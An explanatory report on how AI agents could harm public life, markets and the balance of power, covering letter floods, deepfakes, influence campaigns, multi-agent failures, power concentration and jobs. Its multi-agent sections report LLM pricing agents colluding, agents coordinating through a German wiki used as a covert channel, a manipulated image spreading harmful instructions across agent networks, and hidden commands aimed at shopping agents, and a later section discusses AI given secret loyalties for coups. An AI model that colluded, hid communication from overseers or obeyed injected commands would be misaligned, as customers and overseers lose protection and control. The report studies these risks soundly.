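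The problem changes if 50,000 residents each ask their own agent to write a letter. Nobody has cheated, and many of the residents may be taking part for the first time. But the office still cannot read every letter, and its staff can no longer treat a long, well-argued one as a sign that someone cared enough to spend an evening on it. The harm would be diffuse, because no single letter does damage.

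The council could use AI too, for example to group the letters by argument so that officials read a few from each group. That may work well for a consultation meant to collect reasons, because thousands of letters may make the same few points. But errors or bias in the sorting would affect whose points officials see. An office that must answer every appeal individually cannot read only a sample. It might introduce fees or complicated forms instead, which a property company can manage more easily than a resident with two jobs.

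People have overloaded public offices without AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that after the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents. The case shows that a flood of legitimate requests can disrupt an institution, but it isn't evidence of how often agents will cause such floods.

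### Genuine messages dismissed as fake

As fake recordings become more common, a politician recorded taking a bribe can more believably dismiss the genuine recording as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

Checking a recording takes much longer than making or denying one. In January 2024 an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to "save" their vote for November rather than vote in the primary. Investigators from several states had to trace the source. Ordinary voters have fewer ways to check, and chatbots may not help them. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made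 it themselves.

Exposing a fake can add to the doubt. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a fake campaign makes people suspicious of genuine ones. Opponents can also discredit a real person by calling her a bot. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worried before the 2026 midterms that voters would start to doubt real material. Their worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction rather than a measured effect.

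### News through an agent's summary

An agent that summarises the news can weaken trust even if nobody fakes anything. It finds and selects reports, then merges them into one smooth account, so the reader may not notice that one claim came from a news agency and another from a partisan blog, or that a third is out of date. One speaker at the Oxford symposium had asked a model whether travellers could bring cured ham back from Spain. The answer was yes, based on pages that did not mention temporary restrictions then in force.

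People who get personal news summaries from agents have less shared news to argue about than readers of the same newspaper, who see roughly the same front page. Because each summary is private, rival news outlets cannot point out its mistakes. Publishers may also lose the visits that pay for their reporting, which would leave agents with less reliable material to summarise.

Propagandists can also target the agent's sources. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Its apparent aim is for AI developers to collect the articles as training data. A model trained on them could then repeat their claims to people who would never have visited the sites.

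So far only a minority of people get news from chatbots. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 7% of people worldwide, and about twice that share of those under 35, had used a chatbot for news in the past week. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

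Bode and Groome also report an audit of chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Most of the chatbots were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If a million voters each asked one such question, 50,000 to 80,000 would get a wrong answer at that rate. Some of them would have found wrong information elsewhere, so the harm depends on which sources the chatbot replaces. Agents can also make claims easier to check. The Oxford report describes tools that journalists already use to search thousands of pages of evidence, and that link each claim to the original passage.

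### What influence campaigns have done so far

The *Science* paper on swarms is mostly a forecast. It presents the harms as "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank posts and earn money. In its scenarios, swarms fake agreement across rival groups, run millions of small tests to find the most effective wording, and harass critics until they leave public life. They might also spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until postponing an election seems acceptable.

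The events it documents are more modest. They include deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the Pravda network's apparent attempt to influence AI models. The paper also discusses a 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, which people ran without modern AI. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome the cost and speed limits that human operators face. However, cheaper posts would not necessarily reach more people.

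In a later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. They expect campaigns that combine human operators with AI to come first.

Two campaigns that OpenAI described the same month fit that expectation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026) report what the operators did and how much attention the campaigns got.

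| Campaign | What the operators did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | Posed as an education authority in Peru and asked schools to hold events featuring a divisive Ukrainian nationalist | A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to news of it |
| Russian | Made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Some false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials |
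| Iranian | Placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists | About a dozen outlets carried them, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
| Iranian | Generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies |

The operators seem to have got more attention by deceiving schools and editors than by posting from fake accounts. OpenAI found that campaigns aimed at established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. But not all of an outlet's followers read a given article, so the figure of 2 million overstates the likely audience.

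AI played a limited part in the Russian and Iranian campaigns, which OpenAI said "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. They also ran a fake research centre, where local employees who apparently did not know who controlled it produced much of the published work. The Iranian operators relied more on AI, using it to polish their articles and pitches. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

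OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that another Russian campaign, built around a fake think tank in Israel, also reached relatively small audiences. These cases are evidence that AI does not automatically make propaganda effective. They are weaker evidence about swarms, because OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches on its own services. A well-run swarm would be harder to catch, and its operators could use a downloadable model that no company monitors.

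### What happened in the 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, over 3,000 times the roughly $60,000 spent in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the ads.

The Republicans nevertheless suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often depicted in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. These results fit the conclusion of *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), but they don't establish it, because the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. A better test would compare similar voters who had and had not seen the ads, though it would still measure the effect of ads that people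 commissioned, not of agents campaigning on their own.

In an October poll, 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). The poll shows that many voters felt deceived, but it is a poor measure of how many actually were. People who never discovered that an ad was fake would not count themselves, and others may have mistaken a genuine ad for a fake.

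Election officials have also been surveyed, and Bode and Groome report that the officials' main concerns were the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public confidence. Neither survey shows that confidence fell. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a campaign, and separate the effect of AI from a decline in trust that began long before it.

### Does demand for falsehood matter more than supply?

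Simon and colleagues describe the evidence about actual effects on democratic life as "limited and mixed". Their report summarises a discussion and is not presented as research, but the campaigns and the midterms give little reason to disagree.

One possible explanation is that demand for false stories matters more than supply. The internet already contains more of them than anyone could read, and people tend to choose material that supports what they already believe. If the number of false articles rises from a thousand to a million, readers have no more time to read them, and those who want them could already find them. The narrow audience for the 2016 Twitter operation and the weak effect of hidden persuasion in the chatbot trial by Velez and colleagues both fit this explanation.

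The argument is convincing for false stories that people seek out, but it does not cover every way agents could weaken trust. A council official has to deal with 50,000 letters whether or not she wants them. The members of the town forum did not seek out invented neighbours. Someone who asks an agent for the news usually wants a true answer, so a false one is a problem of supply.

Agents can also affect public debate through a small audience if it includes people who influence many others. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues say this limits the direct reach of a swarm, but that those online include many journalists, politicians and religious leaders. A radio presenter who mistakes posts from a hundred agents for public opinion could pass that impression on to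 listeners who have never been online.

### Proof of personhood and agent labels

Proof of personhood lets someone show online that she is a real person. In one version, an issuer such as a government office checks this once and gives her a digital credential. When she comments on the street closure, her phone uses a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that she holds a valid credential without revealing her name. The council's system accepts one comment per credential, so the property company would need to borrow credentials from 49,500 people.

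Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend credential schemes for public comments and petitions. A credential links a letter to a real person, but it doesn't show that she wrote or believes it. People could sell their credentials, and thieves could take over verified accounts. The scheme also wouldn't reduce the work of reading the letters if 50,000 residents used agents to write letters expressing their real views.

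It would mainly burden people who have few documents or good reasons to hide their identity. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online lack identification, and that using biometric data such as fingerprints or faces raises privacy risks. If 5% of the 500 residents had no accepted document, the council would exclude 25 of them, as many as the imperfect detector rejected. Rules that require real names could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide a person's name from the website, but a dissident may still not want to ask her government for a credential.

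Schroeder and colleagues suggest verified but anonymous posting, repeated checks to catch stolen accounts, and small fees. A one-euro fee would cost the property company 49,500 euros, which it might be willing to pay to protect a project worth millions. Paying the fee could also reveal a resident's identity.

If agents must label themselves, people can stay anonymous and need no documents. But a dishonest operator can leave the label off, and readers may then trust the post more because they assume a person wrote it. Staufer and colleagues found that even honest companies often lack a documented disclosure policy. Cryptographic signatures can record where an image or video came from, but Simon and colleagues say no comparable method exists for text at scale.

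Platforms could instead label accounts they suspect of belonging to a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues propose letting users hide posts from labelled accounts, but warn that swarms could file false reports to get genuine opponents labelled. Even an accurate label can be unfair. A resident who speaks little English might use an agent to explain a real problem with the street closure, and an official might ignore her letter because of the label.

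Institutions can also consult people chosen at random. In 2024 Taiwan invited 447 randomly chosen citizens to discuss deepfake advertisements in 44 online rooms. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the resulting law made platforms liable for such ads, and ads impersonating public figures fell by 94% within a year. Because the organisers choose who takes part, an operator cannot flood the discussion with agents posing as volunteers. The organisers still have to check that those who join are the people they chose, and everyone else still needs a way to submit their views.

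## What can go wrong when many agents act at once?

In the street-closure example, the agents' 50,000 letters overwhelmed the council, although no single letter did any damage. Developers mostly test agents one at a time. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), such tests cannot predict failures that arise only when agents interact.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small experiment. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull left. In the same simulated traffic, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each model was following the rules it was trained on, so testing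 either one alone would probably have revealed no fault.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among multiple agents by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people need them to compete. Errors can also spread from one agent to the next, or appear in many agents at once, whatever their goals.

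### Miscoordination between agents with the same goal

Agents can miscoordinate by making incompatible choices, such as some pulling left and others pulling right, when either would work if they all did the same. They can also miscoordinate by reacting to each other. Suppose a hospital has one agent that books operating theatres and another that books anaesthetists. A patient has a theatre booked for Thursday and an anaesthetist for Friday. The theatre agent moves its booking to Friday to match, but at the same moment the other agent moves the anaesthetist to Thursday, so the operation still can't go ahead. Each agent would pass a test in which the other booking stayed where it was.

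Hammond and colleagues expect many of these failures to disappear as models get better at communicating. The remaining risk is greatest where agents have no time to communicate, as in traffic. If two self-driving cars block an ambulance, the patient inside, who has no agent acting for them, may suffer most.

### Conflict over shared resources

Agents can conflict even when each one is loyal to its user, because users want different things. The travellers' agents that held spare hotel rooms each served their own user, but together they harmed hotels and other guests.

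Hammond and colleagues describe a set of tests called GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Each agent gains by taking a little more than its share, but the resource collapses if they all do. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource going in only 54% of cases.

The choice of model can affect how a group of agents behaves. In another experiment they describe, agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated at rates of about 80% to 90% throughout. GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

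Conflict between agents could also destabilise banks. If a million savers' agents can move money within seconds, each saver gains by withdrawing early from a weak bank. Together the agents could drain the bank before its managers can respond, and savers without agents would be the last to withdraw.

### Collusion without an agreement

Sellers collude when they keep prices high at their customers' expense instead of competing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; updated August 2026) tested whether pricing agents would do this without instructions to. Two agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could not send each other messages and had no information that their rival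 was a machine.

In this simulated market, ordinary competition would produce a price of 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. GPT-4 agents generally settled above the competitive price under both sets of instructions. The set that stressed profit sometimes led to prices above the monopolist's. The other set included a note that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to an average price of 1.69. When the researchers repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that stressed profit, the average price was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level.

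Some of the agents' written plans mentioned avoiding a price war, which may be one reason prices were high. To test this, the researchers returned to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about 0.04 on average, and sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by about the same amount. Plans to avoid a price war therefore seem to explain only a small part of the high prices.

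A seller would struggle to discover in advance that its agent would collude. An agent tested in a market with one seller has nobody to collude with. Asking the model doesn't help either, since ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not lead them to collude. Customers could therefore pay more even if every seller acted in good faith, and competition law may not cover this kind of collusion.

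Competition might still bring prices down. When the researchers gave each firm different instructions, the agent reminded about lower prices charged less and earned more. Sellers therefore have a reason to choose the more competitive instructions, although both agents still priced above the competitive level. Most real markets are also more complicated than two firms selling one product each.

The evidence from real markets involves simpler software. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Research cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, but this is not evidence that those tools collude.

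### A market where agents buy and sell

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with 300 agents representing restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. Her agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. The researchers measured her benefit as the value of the purchase minus its price, and a purchase had value only if it met all her requirements.

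With perfect search, which gave the agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. When an ordinary search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

One likely reason is the agents' bias towards first offers, which shopping platforms could exploit. Across the models, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. One customer who buys this way has little effect on a market, but if every customer's agent does it, a restaurant gains more from replying a second sooner than from improving its food or cutting its prices. A good restaurant with slow software could then lose most of its business.

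The businesses in this market were invented, and the agents did not learn from earlier purchases. In a real market, a customer who got a bad meal might tell the agent to compare more offers next time.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time. If the task has 50 steps and each depends on the one before, the agent has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of finishing without an error. To finish 90% of such tasks without an error, it would have to get about 99.8% of its steps right. The odds are the same if 50 agents each do one step and rely on the previous agent's work.

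This calculation assumes that errors are independent and uncorrected. Catching nine in ten errors after each step would raise the success rate from 60% to 95%. Cascading errors are therefore most dangerous when each agent acts as if an earlier one has already checked the work.

*Governing AI Agents: Cascading Risks, Coordinated Action* (Mohanty, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank where one agent's failure spreads to others. An attacker opens accounts with false credentials by exploiting a flaw in the agent that verifies new customers. A second agent relies on that verification to approve credit, and a third transfers the money before any employee notices. The attacker also steals sensitive identity data, so one agent's failure can harm people who never dealt with the other two.

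News can lose accuracy in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then used the rewritten text to test the model on ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Someone who read only the last version could not easily tell what had changed. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) adds that a group of agents may amplify a false belief even if none of them would spread misinformation individually.

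Attackers can also start a cascade deliberately. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents as they exchanged routine messages.

### The same error in many agents

Suppose five lenders use agents to assess loan applications, and each agent wrongly rejects 5% of the people who would have repaid. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly reject the same person is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. If all five agents run on one model and see the same information, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is one in 20. A regulator that checked any one lender would find a 5% error rate in both cases.

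The table shows what would happen if a million people who would have repaid applied to all five lenders.

| Outcome | Independent errors | One shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | About 226,000 | 50,000 |
| People wrongly rejected by all five | Probably none | 50,000 |

The shared model wrongly rejects fewer people, but it leaves them all with nowhere to borrow. When lenders make independent errors, almost everyone who is wrongly rejected can get a loan elsewhere. People rejected by the shared model may also conclude that they are bad risks, since five lenders seem to agree. The model's owner gains power over all five lenders, but people can be denied loans everywhere without anyone intending it.

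Hiring data suggest that real decisions fall between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.2 million job applications from 2018 to 2022, all screened by one supplier, pymetrics, which scored how applicants played online games. Its models were not agents, but they show what happens when many employers rely on one supplier. Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% failed the screening for all four. If each job had independently screened out the average 42% of applicants, about 3% would have failed all four. A more careful comparison in the paper, using each job's own rejection rate, also found that significantly more people failed the screening for every job they applied for than expected by chance.

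Their most striking figure is that 4% of people who applied for exactly ten jobs failed every screening, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, and found that the number of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what chance would produce. The contrast suggests that sharing a supplier matters, although the two studies covered different kinds of jobs and applicants.

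When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, even the least successful applicant passed 52, so none of them was unsuitable for every job by the supplier's own standards. Some people may still fail everywhere they apply because they are poor candidates, and the study did not test whether the games predict job performance.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm raises the risk of people being shut out everywhere. They also argue that a shared system can combine several algorithms and perform at least as well as if they were used separately. The lending example supports their second argument. If all five lenders followed a majority vote of five models with independent errors, they would wrongly reject about one good applicant in 860, and total wrongful rejections would fall from 250,000 to about 5,800. But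 about 1,160 good applicants would have nowhere to borrow, compared with practically none if each lender used its own model.

When many organisations adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm would make any one of them more accurate when used alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

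### The 2010 flash crash and the case for circuit breakers

Automated traders acting at once can contribute to a market crash. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. Because markets have long contained automated traders that react to the same signals, it could be argued that AI agents add little risk.

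The crash shows that the problem is old and that automated systems can do serious damage together. AI agents could spread the problem beyond trading, because a single language model can run agents that assess loans, screen job applicants and set prices.

Another objection is that circuit breakers, which automatically stop trading when prices move too sharply, already deal with this danger. Trading did pause during the 2010 crash. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for other groups of agents, or make agents return to earlier strategies when their behaviour crosses a set limit.

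Circuit breakers may work well against sudden failures but miss slow or scattered ones. They need a clear sign of trouble and someone with the power to stop everyone at once, and a stock exchange has both. Pricing agents that keep prices 22% too high produce a stable market, so nothing triggers a pause. When five lenders separately reject the same applicant, no single lender can see the pattern.

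### Are laboratory agents too simple?

Most of the evidence on groups of agents comes from simulations. Real businesses have managers, contracts and customers who complain, and any of these could stop a failure that would continue in an experiment. Newer models may also avoid some of the mistakes. In the Microsoft study, businesses used fake credentials and hidden commands to win orders. These tricks often worked on GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them.

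Better models do not solve every problem, however. In some of the Microsoft tests, Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer, as GPT-4o did. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level. Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse.

Recent studies use situations closer to office work. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents that competed for resources, passed work from one agent to the next or made decisions together. The groups reproduced failures familiar from human societies, although nobody had instructed them to. *EAIR* (2026), which examines agents in business workflows, cites research that identified fifteen such risks, including conformity and too much deference to authority. Safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them.

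Laboratory tests can also understate the danger, because researchers can close off channels that agents might use in the real world. Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices. They cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models colluded through other channels. OpenAI's agents found their own channel by using a German wiki as a message board. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes two incidents from 2026 in which agents divided up work, shared discoveries, and sometimes put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group.

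## Could agents concentrate power and income in fewer hands?

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people or organizations control decisions, resources or information. For example, if five lenders run their agents on one company's model, that company can affect who gets a loan without lending any money. Agents could concentrate power in four ways: people might hand their decisions to a few models, online platforms might choose whose agents can enter, political leaders might need fewer people to help them, and institutions might stop depending on ordinary people's work and consent. Each argument relies on premises that nobody has established. The evidence on income is more direct, because economists can already measure jobs and wages, but it is mixed.

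### A few models making millions of decisions

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes how people could collectively lose power as each of them delegates decisions to AI agents. In this scenario, as people come to trust agents more, they give them more important tasks and supervise them less. Because a few companies' models run most of the agents, those models in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Power then shifts to whoever controls the models, or away from humans altogether.

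Suppose 10 million savers each let an agent invest 20,000 euros, and all the agents run on the same model. An update makes the model favor slightly riskier investments, so the agents move 5% of each saver's money from bonds into shares. This shifts only 1,000 euros per saver but 10 billion euros in total, without anyone having asked for it.

The paper is mainly about attitudes to risk. Two people can want the same thing and agree on the odds but still choose differently, because one of them minds a bad outcome more. A developer can make an agent copy its user's attitude or set limits on the risks it takes. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend some limits, since a reckless agent can harm its user and other people. But as the limits tighten, agents' choices reflect the developer's attitude to risk more and the users' less, which can add to the concentration of power.

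The paper gives two reasons why this could be worse than older concentrations of power. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but have no such control over an AI system. People may also be unable to find out what agents did or why, and so be unable to judge whether they would have agreed.

The argument depends on a few companies keeping most of the market, but Clatterbuck and colleagues say only that this is likely at first. It also depends on agents that share a model being under the same control. If each agent follows its own saver's wishes, 10 million people are still making their own decisions, as they would if they all used the same spreadsheet. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one instruction to a shopping assistant greatly increased sales of sponsored books. This shows that a provider can influence many users' choices at once, but not that the same would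 work for pensions or votes.

### Platforms that choose whose agents may enter

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), by a group of academics and an employee of the AI company Imbue, describes how platforms shut agents out. Platforms use software that detects automated visitors, ban agents in their terms of service and sue the companies that make them. They often block or slow agents secretly, so a user may think her agent works badly when the website has obstructed it.

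A large shop could gain power by blocking every agent except its own. Customers who wanted an agent to buy things there would have to use the shop's, so the shop would control both the goods on sale and the agent choosing between them. Rival agents would become less useful overall because they could not buy from such a large seller.

Blocking agents works only if a platform's customers cannot easily go elsewhere. A small hotel website that blocks a traveller's agent will probably lose the booking. The law also has to let platforms block agents, and a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is testing whether it does.

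The assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, can shop in a user's password-protected Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, and a similar California law, alleging that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

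On 9 March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

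The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions that the user's computer carries out on Amazon's site. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the claim that the assistant might not pick the best price.

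In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity. According to the August opinion, quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The ruling gives agents only limited protection. The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws, so Amazon can still sue for breach of contract. A court might also treat an agent differently if it contacts Amazon directly from its maker's servers or acts with more autonomy.

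The ruling also doesn't stop Amazon from using technical barriers. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed a revised complaint against Perplexity the next day and that both moves rely on contract law. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

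Amazon says Meta's AI assistant, Muse, does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. If Amazon is right, it has a legitimate security reason for blocking Muse. But Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, places the dispute in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. A security rule can also protect a company's market position, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose matters more.

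### Leaders who need fewer helpers

Someone who wants to seize power in a country illegally has always needed other people's help. Soldiers must surround the parliament, officials must carry out orders and engineers must keep communications working. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work.

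They identify three dangers. A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. Insiders could build a secret loyalty into systems that others believe to be neutral. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. A general who once needed 10,000 soldiers to obey might need only the few people who control a fleet of armed drones.

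There is some evidence that machines refuse less often than people do, such as the die-rolling experiment by Köbis and colleagues. But lying about dice for a few cents is very different from overthrowing a government, and developers can train models to refuse to take part in serious crimes.

For a coup of this kind to work, AI would have to do the work of soldiers and officials reliably, including in the physical world. The plotters would also need to control it without being found out, and their opponents would have to lack comparable systems. None of these conditions is established, but competition between countries could make the first easier to meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first, according to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic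 vision of surrendering human agency*.

Caution about releasing powerful models could also leave fewer people with access to them. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites reporting that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether some internal models could be released safely at all. Keeping such a model private stops criminals from using it, but leaves its abilities with the company that built it.

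### Institutions that stop depending on people

Power could also shift without anyone plotting to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, resign or emigrate.

AI would weaken that influence in stages. Organisations that replaced people with cheaper AI would outcompete those that didn't, so even reluctant organisations would do the same. As governments came to rely more on taxes from AI companies than on taxes from wages, they would have less reason to listen to citizens, who would have fewer ways to pressure them. The changes would also reinforce each other, since companies that grew rich through automation could pay for lobbying and media that favour more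 automation.

For example, a government that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages and a twentieth from AI companies would have much more to fear from a general strike than from an AI company's threat to leave. If the two shares were reversed, it would have much more to fear from the company's threat.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all the human work that institutions value, because people who remain essential to even a few important tasks keep some bargaining power. It also assumes that institutions treat people well largely because they need them. Democracies already pay pensions to people who will never work again, which suggests that laws and moral beliefs matter too. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote and have working relatives, and that no democracy has yet had to function when hardly anyone's labour was needed. Present evidence cannot settle whether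 institutions would still treat people well if they no longer needed their work.

A third premise is that people would fail to stop the process while they still could, perhaps because they would not understand it in time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", including in finance and politics.

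These routes could also combine. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth could do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Automation can reduce demand for labour, which lowers wages or raises unemployment. The best-known sign of this comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do.

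Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. This estimate allows for firm-wide changes, such as a fall in sales. Among software developers of that age, employment fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Older workers in the exposed occupations did not suffer a similar decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI mainly to automate tasks rather than for assistance.

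AI may not be the whole explanation. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose in 2022. Comparing workers within the same firm removes the effects of shocks that hit everyone there, but not of a shock that hit junior programmers in particular. The researchers found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes this alternative explanation less likely.

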